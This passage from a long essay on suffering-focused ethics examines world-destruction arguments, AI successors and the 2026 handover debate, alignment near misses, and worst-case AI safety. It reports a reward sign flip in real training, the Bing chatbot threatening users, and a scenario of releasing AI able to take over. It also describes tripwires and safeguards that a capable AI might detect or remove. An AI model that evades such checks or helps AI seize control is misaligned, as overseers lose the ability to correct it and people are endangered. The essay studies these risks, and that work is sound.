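They could give absolute priority to reducing any chance of torture, however small. Suppose someone can either cure a million people of migraines, which fall below the threshold, or reduce the chance that one person is tortured by one in a trillion. Absolute priority would require that person to let the migraines continue. Nearly every choice slightly affects the chance of torture somewhere, so other considerations would matter only to break exact ties. An inhabited future with any chance of torture, even one in 10¹⁰⁰, would also be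 worse than an empty one.

They could instead give priority to preventing torture only when the torture is certain. But outcomes are rarely certain, so this priority would almost never affect a real decision.

Or they could ignore chances below some level, say one in a million. Then someone could take a million independent risks, each just under the limit, and end up with about a 63% chance that somebody is tortured. If each act is permissible, it seems odd that doing all of them could be absolutely wrong. Huemer gives a courtroom example in a later blog post, *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to punish anyone with more than a 5% chance of being innocent. Two defendants who are each 96% likely to be guilty may then each be punished, but there is a 7.84% chance that at least one of them is innocent. Whether punishing both is absolutely wrong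 then depends on whether we judge the two punishments separately or as a single policy.

Counting everyone's risks together would avoid the inconsistency, but then courts would need ever stronger evidence as the number of trials grew. Another option is to limit the risk to each individual. A 10% limit would rule out an act with a 10.1% chance of torturing one person. But if the benefits were large enough, it would permit randomly choosing one of ten groups of a million people each and torturing everyone in it. A million people would certainly be tortured, but each person's risk beforehand would be only 10%.

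A reader of the blog post objects that knowingly punishing an innocent person differs from knowing that some of the people you have punished are innocent. That distinction may help someone who believes in absolute rules about how to treat people, but not someone ranking futures, because torture makes a future worse whether or not anyone could have identified the victim in advance. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues more generally that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

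Huemer's own solution is to give every reason a finite weight and multiply it by the probability that the reason applies. If preventing one certain case of torture matters as much as preventing a billion headaches, preventing a one-in-a-million chance of torture matters as much as preventing a thousand headaches. Small risks then matter in proportion to their probability, and torture still counts as extremely bad. But this makes the threshold a very large exchange ratio again, so enough barely happy lives could make up for the torture of billions.

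## Checking whether the ranking would justify ending the world

Some people's values, forecasts and caution together imply that an empty future would be better than the one humanity can expect. R. N. Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism concerns what such a person ought to do. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill all humans instantly and painlessly. The people now alive are certain to suffer at least a little before they die naturally, so using the weapon would certainly result in less suffering. If the right act is always the one that leaves the least suffering, the ruler has a duty to kill everyone. Smart thought this would plainly be wicked, so a theory that requires it must be wrong.

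A single future headache is enough for the argument, so it needs no forecast about dictators or digital minds. It is also slightly older than Smart's article. According to *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it in 1955 against his own view that good things cannot make up for certain evils.

### Which views require the ruler to act

Smart's conclusion depends on a ranking that puts an empty future first and on a rule that people must always bring about the best outcome they can. Views that share the rule but rank futures differently have different implications for what the ruler should do.

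Strict negative utilitarians must use the weapon in any world where someone would otherwise suffer. Tranquilists must too, if they adopt the rule, since someone will always crave something. People with a lexical threshold view must use it only if suffering beyond the threshold would otherwise happen. Such suffering is nearly certain in practice, because people are being tortured today.

On a weighted view, the ruler's duty depends on the forecast. With k at 10, the optimist described earlier, who expects 23 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, must not use the weapon, while the pessimist, who expects 2.6, must. Even with k = 1, which is classical utilitarianism, the ruler could be required to use it. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, wrote that a classical utilitarian could be a "benevolent world exploder" only by sharing Schopenhauer's belief that beings are mostly more miserable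 than happy. Knutsson points out that much less pessimism would be enough. Everyone alive today could be happy, and a classical utilitarian would still have to kill them if their descendants were going to be miserable enough.

Under the Asymmetry, the result depends on how long humanity would last. Suppose that the eight billion people now alive have remaining lives worth +20 each, or 160 billion in total, and that 1% of future people will have lives at −50. The other 99% will have good lives, which count for nothing on this view because those people don't exist yet, so future people subtract an average of 0.5 each. With ten billion people alive at a time, each living for eighty years, their misery outweighs the happiness of everyone now alive after about 2,600 years. Someone who accepts both the Asymmetry and the rule must use the weapon if humanity would otherwise last much longer than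 that.

The objection doesn't apply to Popper's idea of giving priority to reducing suffering in public policy, or to the views Knutsson and Vinding describe on which people also have rights, because these views don't include the rule.

### Killing everyone to make room for happier beings

Knutsson replies to Smart that classical utilitarianism has the same problem. In 1984, the philosopher Dale Jamieson argued that a classical utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived replace them. If the replacements would be even slightly happier, the killing becomes a duty. The replacements could be genetically modified people or sentient machines, and the people killed could be living in a paradise. Philosophers have barely discussed this argument since, though they continue to cite Smart's.

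The table compares four views, each combined with the rule that people must bring about the best outcome. The figures are total units of happiness and suffering, and each row is a choice between only the two options given. In the first and third rows, some of the suffering is beyond the threshold.

| Choice | Classical, k = 1 | Weighted, k = 10 | Lexical threshold | Strict negative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
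| Leave a world with 100 happiness and 20 suffering, or kill everyone in it | Leave | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Leave a paradise with 100 happiness and one pinprick, or kill everyone in it | Leave | Leave | Leave | Kill |
| Leave a world with 100 happiness and 20 suffering, or replace it with one that has 1,000 and 200 | Replace | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Leave a flawless paradise with 100 happiness, or replace it with one that has 101 | Replace | Replace | Replace | Either is right |

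Every view in the table requires killing everyone in at least one case. Knutsson concludes that Smart's argument gives nobody a reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism, and expects the same to hold for prioritarianism.

Knutsson also finds the classical utilitarian's killings harder to accept. He argues that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to attack the public, whereas killing people so that others can enjoy more happiness prevents nothing bad. But the vet's patient is the one suffering, and the police officer's target is the one causing the danger. Most of the ruler's victims would pose no danger and would have tolerable lives that they want to continue, so these examples support the ruler less than Knutsson suggests.

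The last row has another problem, which his comparison leaves out. He defines a negative utilitarian's act as right if it leaves no more suffering than any alternative would. In a paradise without suffering, killing everyone would leave no more suffering than sparing them, so the killer would do nothing wrong, even without any replacements or any reason for the killing. Classical utilitarianism forbids that. Knutsson can answer that nothing good would be lost, because he doesn't believe in positive experiences. He reports that even at moments of great success, he has mainly felt relief. Few people describe their own best moments that way, so this answer won't reassure many.

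Utilitarians sometimes say that a good person would develop habits and principles that rule out killing, even if killing were occasionally best. Knutsson rejects this defence for both theories because the killing would still be the right act, and because with so much at stake, it might be best for at least some people, such as presidents, to be willing to carry it out.

### Whether replacement is realistic

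Unusual cases matter less to a theory if they will never arise, so Smart's supporters could say that replacing humanity is fantasy. Knutsson thinks the replacement case is about as likely to arise as Smart's. Nobody has anything like the ruler's weapon, and even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. He cites Tomasik's view that the only known technology very likely to kill everyone is AI that matches people across a wide range of abilities. Such a system might expand into space for resources and create far more sentient beings than it destroyed. Replacement may therefore be the most realistic way for humanity to die out.

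That supports Knutsson's parallel. It also gives suffering-focused people a strong reason to fear this kind of extinction, since the replacements might suffer. Classical utilitarians have reason to be careful too, because a botched replacement could ruin the future they hope for.

Even a classical utilitarian who trusted the AI would gain almost nothing from killing anyone. If the cosmos could hold 10³⁵ happy minds, leaving ten billion humans alone on Earth would reduce the total by at most about one part in 10²⁵. That loss still matters to a classical utilitarian, but almost any benefit from keeping the peace would outweigh it. A negative utilitarian could leave Earth alone for a similar reason, as long as its people never spread suffering elsewhere.

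If the parallel holds, it helps only someone who has to choose between these two theories, because two theories that both require a monstrous act may both be false. Both include the rule that one must always bring about the best outcome, so that rule is the natural thing to give up. A person can drop it and keep either ranking of futures. But strict negative utilitarians would still have to rank a paradise with one pinprick below an empty future.

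### The dispute over AI successors

In 2026, the replacement argument became part of a public dispute about the people who build AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and wrote the AI Frontiers essay on utilitarians, worries that utilitarians might one day have to choose between protecting humanity and allowing a far happier cosmos, though he doesn't accuse them of planning to kill anyone. In his example, the public votes to limit AI's power and keep humans in control. Utilitarians see this as a "lock-in" that would prevent an enormous amount of future happiness, so they release AI systems that can take over, and accept some risk that humanity dies out.

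Hendrycks distinguishes utilitarians from "accelerationists", who welcome AI successors because they value intelligence or evolutionary fitness. One accelerationist, the Turing Award winner Rich Sutton, said that human extinction would be OK if people were really holding the universe back. Hendrycks considers utilitarians the greater danger because they have more influence and sound compassionate. According to Hendrycks, many senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have roots in effective altruism. He says it may make sense for the US government to block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies once those companies depend less on individual researchers. He would like AI to follow common-sense morality instead, and he proposes a theory called Eigenism, which gives more weight to the well-being of those one is more closely connected to.

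Some of the people he discusses have since made relevant statements, but mostly about whether AI should govern people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November, in response to an Axios report, that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or people's right to govern themselves. In the same post, he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will to AI (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. He adds that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI have also rejected handing control to AI, but he thinks the companies have no workable alternative. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks both that Amodei's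 writing reasonably suggests he supports a handover and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

None of this answers Hendrycks's question about extinction, which is separate from the question of control. Someone could want AI to govern because they expect it to keep humans safe, and someone who insists on democratic control could still vote for a risky project.

Hendrycks quotes Matthew Adelstein in favour of handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Two months before the essay appeared, Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), called the danger that misaligned AI would destroy humanity "certainly a serious risk", though he also argued that survival shouldn't be the only aim.

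EA Forum users replied more directly in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion of the essay. One said that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned about extinction. Utilitarians may also want humans to stay in charge because AI systems might not be able to feel, or might be miserable. Another user pointed out that a misaligned AI would not be trying to make anyone happy, so even people who want blissful successors have a reason to first work out how to give AI the right goals. These are good reasons for a utilitarian to protect humanity today, but they depend on doubts about AI that better evidence could remove.

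One contributor to the same discussion objects that Hendrycks rejects impartial concern for everyone's well-being because it leads to a conclusion that he and others dislike, although slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. The comparison is only partly fair, because slave owners stood to lose an unjust privilege, whereas people killed to make room for happier minds would lose their lives. Another contributor objects that the paper on Eigenism gives a family dog about 75% as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined.

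Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the debate's focus on AI successors. Many people in the technology industry reject the idea that AI should replace us but want humans to transform themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers. Torres calls this pro-extinctionist too, since biological humanity would still disappear. Whether or not that label is right, how biological humanity disappears matters greatly to whether anyone does wrong. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, a classical utilitarian, writes that people should step down in favour of wiser and happier beings, and describes a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual change in mind and never recommends killing anyone.

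### What rights and consent forbid

Most people who think the ruler would do wrong believe, without comparing theories, that the ruler has no right to kill people who want to live, whatever the effect on total suffering. Someone can accept this and still think an empty future would be better, just as a doctor can think it would be better for five patients to live than one and still refuse to kill a healthy visitor for the organs.

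But many people who believe in rights also think they may be overridden to prevent a great enough disaster, and the disasters here are as large as any could be. If a ruler could prevent a million years of universal torment only by killing everyone now, an absolute right to life would forbid it. Someone who thinks rights sometimes give way has to say how bad the future would need to be and how certain of it the ruler would need to be. Smart's own case is far below any plausible threshold, since it requires only the suffering found in ordinary lives.

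Much of what is wrong in Smart's example is that the ruler kills people without their consent. If everyone freely decided to have no more children, humanity would die out without anyone being killed, and far fewer people would call that wicked. In a hell whose inhabitants all begged for death, granting their request would not violate their rights. So the ruler violates people's rights, but this does not show that an empty future must be worse than an inhabited one.

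### Häyry's needs and the reasons to preserve humanity

The philosopher Matti Häyry, who also argues against having children, has tried to revise negative utilitarianism so that it doesn't require the killing. In *Exit Duty Generator* (2024), he replaces the aim of minimising suffering with that of reducing the frustration of two needs, not to suffer and not to have one's autonomy overridden. Painless killing would spare the ruler's victims any suffering, but it would override their autonomy completely. When meeting one being's needs would frustrate another's, Häyry sets the case aside for a fuller ethical analysis instead of adding up the results.

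This gives the ruler no duty to kill, but it also leaves many comparisons of futures undecided. Almost every choice that affects the long-term future helps some people and frustrates others, so Häyry's principle would require further analysis of nearly all of them. He also adjusts the theory using his own judgements about murder and extinction, which is a normal way to develop a moral theory. But because he designed it partly to avoid Smart's conclusion, the fact that it does so is not independent evidence that it is right.

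Other philosophers give reasons to preserve humanity that do not rely on the value of adding happy lives. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine living a full life while knowing that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile, so nobody dies early but no one is born. Scheffler thinks that in either case many people would lose the motivation to look for a cure for cancer, build institutions or carry on traditions. He concludes that much of what matters to us now depends on our confidence that people we will never meet will live after us.

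A sudden, painless weapon would leave nobody to feel that loss. But Scheffler's reasons aren't only about feelings. People who love a language, a craft or a science want it to continue, and the weapon would defeat that wish even if they didn't live to know it.

Johann Frick, who defends the Asymmetry, argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable for its own sake. People can value something by preserving it, as they do with a great painting, without making as much of it as possible. He can therefore think it would be terrible for humanity to die out without thinking that a couple has any reason to have a happy child, or that a galaxy of a trillion people is better than a planet of a billion.

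The value of humanity's survival has a limited effect on the ranking of futures. Suppose it adds a fixed 1,000 units to any future with people in it, and suffering exceeds happiness by one unit per century after applying k. A future is then better than an empty one if it lasts less than a thousand centuries, and worse if it lasts longer. On a lexical threshold view, no such bonus could make up for torture. Scheffler's and Frick's arguments are better understood as reasons for the living to look after humanity than as an extra term in the sum, and they clearly count against using the ruler's weapon in an ordinary world. They are much weaker in an entrenched dystopia, where what survives may have few of the qualities that made humanity worth preserving.

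### Why suffering-focused writers oppose causing extinction

Most people who think the expected future is worse than an empty one still reject any attempt to bring about extinction. Pettigrew, whose model favoured hastening extinction, doesn't recommend doing so. Suffering-focused writers give several reasons for rejecting such attempts.

An attempt to cause human extinction might leave survivors. Suppose the chance of an entrenched dystopia is 2% now but would be 4% among survivors, because they would be poorer, more frightened and more willing to obey. The attempt would then reduce the chance of dystopia only if it were more than 50% likely to succeed. With a 1% chance of success, it would raise the chance of dystopia to 3.96% and cause immense suffering. If only humans died, there would also be room for more wild animals, and nobody would be left to help them.

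People who want to reduce suffering also have much to gain from cooperation. Suppose they have 2% of the influence over the future, and people who want humanity to survive have the rest. They would lose a fight over extinction and use up everything they had. But nearly everyone dislikes torture, so the majority might agree to precautions that require little sacrifice, such as designing AI systems that can't suffer intensely, in return for help with shared goals. This is why Althaus and Gloor urge people with suffering-focused values to work with those who are trying to prevent extinction.

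Such agreements require trust. Knutsson observes that critics have long portrayed negative utilitarians as dangerous fanatics, and Hendrycks's essay is an example of a critic calling for measures against people because of what their moral theory might allow. A researcher suspected of welcoming extinction would find it hard to work with governments, AI companies or other researchers. Knutsson adds that people often pick up subtle signs of what someone is prepared to do, so hiding such a willingness may not work.

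Finally, anyone who weighs happiness against suffering could be wrong. Someone might be 70% sure that an empty future would be better and 30% sure that killing everyone would be the worst crime imaginable. If they count the benefit as 1 and the crime as −10, the expected value of killing everyone is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. Extinction also can't be undone, while survivors who came to favour it could still choose it later.

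No one knows how to compare the claims of different moral theories on one scale. If someone gave even a 1% chance to a lexical threshold view on which torture is infinitely bad, that view would outweigh every finite concern and could favour killing everyone. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely one thinks it is, and the delegates bargain. Delegates who consider extinction the worst possible crime would give up almost anything else to prevent it, so those most concerned with torture could get a great deal in exchange for agreeing not to end humanity. That result depends on how the bargaining works, but a theory wouldn't win simply because it treats the stakes as infinite.

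### Whether the reasons are principled

Smart's ruler shows which of these reasons depend on circumstances. The weapon can't fail, so it can't leave survivors in a worse world. Nobody will be left to feel betrayed, refuse future cooperation or take revenge. The practical reasons that suffering-focused writers give most often therefore don't apply to the ruler.

One argument for cooperation, described by Knutsson, might still apply. It holds that an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents do in similar situations elsewhere in a very large universe. If the ruler overrides everyone else's values, the ruler should expect similar agents to do the same, including some with very different values. A peaceful choice would be evidence that they also choose peacefully. The argument relies on a disputed theory of decision-making and on there being enough such agents. Knutsson thinks it protects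 classical and negative utilitarians equally well.

Even with a perfect weapon, the ruler could be wrong about morality, and the victims would still want to live. People who give weight to moral uncertainty, or to rights and consent, can therefore say that the ruler would do wrong by using it. A strict negative utilitarian who is completely confident, and who accepts that one must bring about the best outcome, can't make either objection and must accept Smart's conclusion that the ruler should use the weapon.

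The other reasons are practical but not weak. Nobody has a weapon that can't fail, and nobody is likely to get one without first needing other people's trust. But a person who refuses to cause extinction only because it would backfire might change their mind if the facts changed. Anyone deciding whether to cooperate with them has good reason to ask whether they would also refuse if the attempt were certain to work.

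## Deciding which AI safety and extinction-prevention work to support

Someone who refuses to cause extinction still has to decide how much effort to put into preventing it. Gloor argues that people with downside-focused views should give low priority to preventing pandemics and nuclear war and high priority to work on AI, because an AI catastrophe would leave a very different world behind than a pandemic or nuclear war would.

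### Pandemics, nuclear war and recovery

A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would probably leave survivors whose descendants could rebuild. Gloor estimates a chance of about 80 to 93% that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay space colonisation, though he says he hasn't studied the question in much detail and relies largely on conversations with researchers, especially at the Future of Humanity Institute. A delay of thousands of years hardly matters when galaxies last for billions. The catastrophe would therefore change the far future either by preventing colonisation, which has a 7 to 20% chance, or by changing which civilisation colonises space.

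For someone who counts only suffering, DiGiovanni's test for colonisation by other species or aliens also applies to a human civilisation rebuilt after a catastrophe. If d is the chance that survivors rebuild and colonise, preventing the catastrophe reduces suffering only if their civilisation would cause more than 1/d times as much suffering as ours. That means at least 8% more suffering if d is 93%, and at least 25% more if d is 80%.

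Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilisation would more likely than not be worse. It might start with harsher values and more hostile politics, and without our fossil fuels it would probably be poorer at each level of technology. But it might have been civilised for longer by the time it built advanced AI. He tentatively concludes that these differences are too small to make up for the greater chance of colonisation. Nobody can estimate to within 25% how a hypothetical civilisation would behave, so the test can't really show whether prevention helps or harms. It does show that prevention is an unreliable way to reduce far-future suffering, which is enough to make it a low priority for someone with that aim.

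Gloor also estimates that eliminating all biological and nuclear risks would make colonisation 10 to 20% more likely. That is roughly right if a catastrophe would otherwise be certain. If the chance of one were 10%, eliminating that risk would raise the chance of colonisation by only 0.7 to 2 percentage points.

He is more confident about projects that help survivors rebuild. If such a project did nothing except make recovery more likely, he would expect it to increase suffering, because it would lead to colonisation from a worse starting point. But real projects have other effects. For example, new ways to produce food after a collapse might only speed up a recovery that would happen anyway, and survivors who start with more might build a better society.

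This leaves out the billions of deaths, which Gloor also takes seriously, and any future happiness. Someone with a k of 10 who shared the optimist's forecast described earlier would see a large benefit in preventing these catastrophes.

### Leaving the decision to wiser descendants

Many people are unsure how much weight to give suffering. Some of them think this uncertainty is a reason to prevent extinction, because survival has *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open. Survivors could still decide against colonising space, as the optimists discussed earlier point out, but nobody could reverse extinction.

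Gloor's reply resembles that of Brauner and Grosse-Holz. He says the plan relies on concern for suffering in the futures that need it least, because the worst futures are mostly ones in which no thoughtful, compassionate people are in control. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an EA Forum post, collects passages that make the same point. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that people might start settling space before they had finished thinking, and that the distances between their settlements would then make it very hard to agree on a change of course.

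Suppose there is a 30% chance that thoughtful descendants will control the future. In a tenth of those cases, colonisation would cause 20 units of harm, but they would recognise this and stop, which prevents an expected 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6 units. In the other 70% of futures, suppose there is a 40% chance of 100 units of harm, none of which the option to stop would prevent. The expected harm from those futures is 0.7 × 0.4 × 100 = 28 units, so the option to stop removes only about 2% of the total expected harm.

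The best defence of option value relies on the chance that we are wrong about what matters, not on our descendants stopping anything. Gloor accepts that later generations might discover, for example, that the universe already contains vast suffering that only a spacefaring civilisation could relieve. They would also still have some risks of suffering to reduce. If long reflection led most people to value happy lives highly, those futures would probably be good by that standard. Gloor thinks these points make survival considerably more important for someone with real sympathy for upside-focused views, but he rejects the claim that even a 1% credence in such views would make preventing extinction a top priority.

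Survival keeps options open only if people who would use them well have some power. Anyone who finds the argument convincing therefore has a reason to work on who controls the future as well as on preventing extinction.

### The 2025 debate

In March 2025, the EA Forum held a debate on whether extra effort does more good by making extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which we survive. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) introduced a written discussion between several philosophers, funders and activists. In the debate, our extinction meant the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so conscious AIs that outlived humans would count as survivors.

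That definition strongly affected the estimates. A user called finm put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, because almost any AI that killed us would survive. MacAskill estimated a 1 to 5% chance of an event this century after which technologically capable intelligence would never evolve on Earth again. Greg Colbourn, a campaigner for a global pause in AI development, estimated about 90% if AI development continues on its present course. He expected a misaligned AI to destroy all life, and he doubted that such an AI would count as life or matter morally.

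MacAskill favoured improving the future over preventing extinction, mainly because few people are trying to improve it. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to cut by a tenth of a percentage point the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. He didn't expect governments to spend that much, but thought demand for reducing the risk would grow as the dangers became clearer. But almost nobody wants to pay to make a misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future after it has killed us. Tremlett and another user doubted that a figure designed for road safety and similar decisions could measure what people would pay to avoid extinction.

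Mogensen raised a stronger objection: extinction is permanent, whereas improvements to values and institutions may fade. He thought the case for improving the future might depend on a *lock-in*, an event that fixes values or institutions for a very long time. MacAskill replied that he considers a lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction, for instance because AI could enforce an institution's rules indefinitely. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. Another participant, the funder Tyler John, roughly described efforts to shape the long-term future as attempts by people with particular values to seize long-term power.

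MacAskill thinks happy new lives have great value, but his argument also supports work on s-risks, since preventing vast suffering is one way to improve the futures in which we survive. The argument would make this work a priority even for someone who wants humanity to spread through space. But Mogensen's objection applies to work on s-risks too. A law against cruelty to digital minds would do little about suffering in a million years unless something made the law last.

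### What alignment work changes

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, could kill every human and still spread through space for resources. That would bring the risks described earlier of programs that suffer and of conflict between AIs. A pandemic or nuclear war would set technology back, but this AI would develop it to its limits, so d in the test applied to pandemics above would be close to 1. The main question is then whether the AI would cause more suffering than a human-controlled civilisation.

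Researchers who worry about s-risks disagree about how likely they are. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), by Kaj Sotala and Gloor, argues that they are about as probable and severe as extinction risks. In its later guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, but neither claim is based on data.

*Alignment* work, which tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, might seem an obvious way to reduce suffering. An AI that cared about suffering would accept slightly slower programs to avoid it. But alignment affects different dangers in different ways:

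| Source of suffering | Likely effect of alignment work |
|---|---|
| An indifferent AI runs programs that suffer | Reduces it |
| An AI has almost the right goals, with a disastrous error | Makes it more likely if the work only partly succeeds |
| A rival AI threatens to create suffering to win concessions | May increase it, since such threats work only against an AI that cares |
| Cruel people control an AI | Increases it, because the AI does what they want |
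| Ordinary people overlook some kinds of mind | Leaves it in place, and may increase it, because people like to create living things |

The last danger requires no technical failure. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that an AI aligned with our current values could make our present neglect of suffering permanent.

The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that alignment work is unlikely to reduce s-risks reliably. Gloor is a little more positive. He thinks that, from a downside-focused perspective, it is roughly neutral or slightly good if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and very good if they pay close attention. He also points out that AI companies would try to align their systems even if every altruistic researcher stopped, so these researchers mainly affect how carefully companies do it. This weakens the argument that their work is harmful.

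Whether alignment research reduces expected suffering depends on how much suffering the worst almost aligned AIs would cause. Suppose that an aligned AI would lead to 1 unit of suffering and an indifferent one to 10. Some research makes the indifferent outcome 10 percentage points less likely, with 8 of those points going to full alignment and 2 to almost aligned AIs. The research then reduces expected suffering as long as an almost aligned AI causes less than 46 units, or 4.6 times as much as an indifferent one. If only a tenth of a point goes to almost aligned AIs and the rest to full alignment, the limit rises to about 900 units.

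### Near misses

A near miss, meaning an AI with almost the right goals, is dangerous because the AI has a detailed model of what is good and bad for people. An error in that model could lead it to create a far worse world than an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips.

Tomasik gives two examples on his website, Reducing Suffering. In one, humans ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible, but its definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds suffer from severe mental illnesses. In the other, an AI is supposed to maximize V, a perfect mathematical description of everything humans value. A mistaken minus sign makes it minimize V instead, and it fills galaxies with the things people most dread.

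A sign error has reversed a real system's goal, although Tomasik calls the second example a toy and basic checks ought to catch such an error. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes OpenAI experiments in which people rated a language model's text and the model learned to write what they rated highly. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

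Because the raters had detailed instructions about what was bad, the model learned to produce that kind of text when the sign of the reward flipped. The harm was a batch of obscene text from a model that couldn't act on the world, and the researchers could fix the bug and start again. The episode shows that a near miss can happen in a real training run, but not how likely one would be in a system that many teams had checked.

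Even a tiny chance of a reversed goal can matter a great deal, because suffering is rare compared with how much is physically possible. Tomasik gives the example of a universe that will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. If the chance of a reversed goal were more than one in a million, its expected harm would outweigh the good of removing all that suffering. He calls this calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall.

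Tomasik also thinks near-miss risk first rises and then falls as alignment research progresses. There is no risk if nobody tries to give AI human values or if everybody succeeds. Suppose x is both the chance that developers manage to point an AI at human values and the chance that, if they do, they get every detail right. The chance of a near miss is then x(1 − x). Raising x from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the risk from 16% to 21%, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 reduces it from 21% to 16%. The risk peaks at x = 0.5, and nobody knows whether we are above or below that point.

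Many near misses might be no worse than an indifferent AI. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness could still avoid creating minds in physical agony, while an indifferent AI would have no reason to avoid it. An AI with a distorted idea of sentience might create few sentient beings. Gloor expects that most flawed attempts would cause about as much suffering as a typical misaligned AI. The danger comes mainly from a small minority of exceptionally bad errors, so it makes sense to target those errors rather than oppose alignment work in general.

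### Worst-case AI safety

Tobias Baumann calls technical work meant to prevent the worst outcomes, rather than achieve the best ones, *worst-case AI safety*. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, he explains that the aim is to design AI that avoids s-risks even if it fails to share human values. Part of this is fail-safe design, the engineering practice of building systems that do limited damage when they break.

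Gloor gives three examples. A *corrigible* AI, one that lets people correct it, gives them more time to notice a flawed goal before it does lasting harm. An AI that asks what a human overseer would approve of after long thought is less likely to act on a crude rule. Developers could first build a limited system that helps prevent an arms race, and leave the hard question of what humans value until later.

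In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, argues that developers should keep their designs far away from any that could produce "a fate worse than death". For this reason, he thinks early systems shouldn't try to represent all human values. If an AI had a full representation of those values, V, a single flipped sign could make it minimise V instead of maximising it. An enemy who wanted to threaten the AI could also look at V to find the worst possible threat.

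Yudkowsky thinks a decoy would not protect against an error that flips the sign of an AI's goal. Developers would tell the AI that the worst thing in the world is a piece of paper with a certain code on it, so that if the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with harmless paper. But he thinks the AI would realise that nobody would make such papers if its own goal didn't mention them. The easiest way to prevent them would be to remove the decoy from its successors' goals.

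He prefers an early AI that performs limited tasks and avoids all side effects except those its operators have approved. It would not need a description of hell. If it learned from examples labelled by humans, they could give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". A flipped sign would then lead to nothing worse than death.

This design makes the AI safer but leaves it unable to distinguish death from torture, a difference that a suffering-focused person would normally want it to care about very much. If it had to choose between letting people die and letting a captor torture them for years, it would have no basis for choosing. The design makes sense for a system with narrow tasks, but becomes harder to defend as the system makes more decisions on its own.

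*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, also by Baumann, lists other possibilities:

- Several independent safeguards could each shut down an AI that was about to create large amounts of suffering.
- A *tripwire* could offer the AI an apparent chance to gain something by extortion or by causing suffering, and shut it down if it accepted.
- A cautious backup goal could take over if the main one failed.
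- An AI under test could have a simple, harmless goal, so that it would not cause astronomical suffering if it escaped.

Baumann warns that many or all of these measures may prove infeasible. A highly capable AI might recognise a tripwire, and would usually have a reason to remove safeguards that got in its way. In a comment on his introduction, a researcher who had earlier proposed similar measures writes that most of those ideas now seem "way too 'clumsy'" compared with the leading approaches to alignment. The researcher instead recommends research on bargaining and threats, which includes work on safe Pareto improvements.

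Baumann's best argument for the field is that companies have to make AI do what customers want, so alignment will attract money as AI improves. Nobody earns anything by making sure that a failure would not cause severe suffering. A critic replies in the comments that one alignment method can serve many purposes, just as one search engine answers unrelated questions. Baumann agrees that a good method could align an AI with the goal of reducing suffering, but expects developers to use it for other goals.

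Yudkowsky's proposal has become harder to follow since he wrote it in 2017, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including descriptions of many forms of cruelty. Developers can't easily withhold this knowledge, but they may be able to influence whether a model is inclined to act on it.

### Experiments on AI personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk now puts most of its experimental effort into that problem. Its *2025 Plans* considered three subjects for work with language models: their personas, their behaviour in long interactions with each other, and their use as research assistants. The Center chose personas and, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, planned to hire one to three more researchers to study them. In this research, a persona is a group of tendencies that go together, much like a human character.

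The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains why the Center is interested in malevolent personas. If AI systems end up misaligned, its staff would much rather those systems be indifferent than malicious. They worry most about sadism, spite and a desire to punish. One of their early examples was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which briefly threatened its users.

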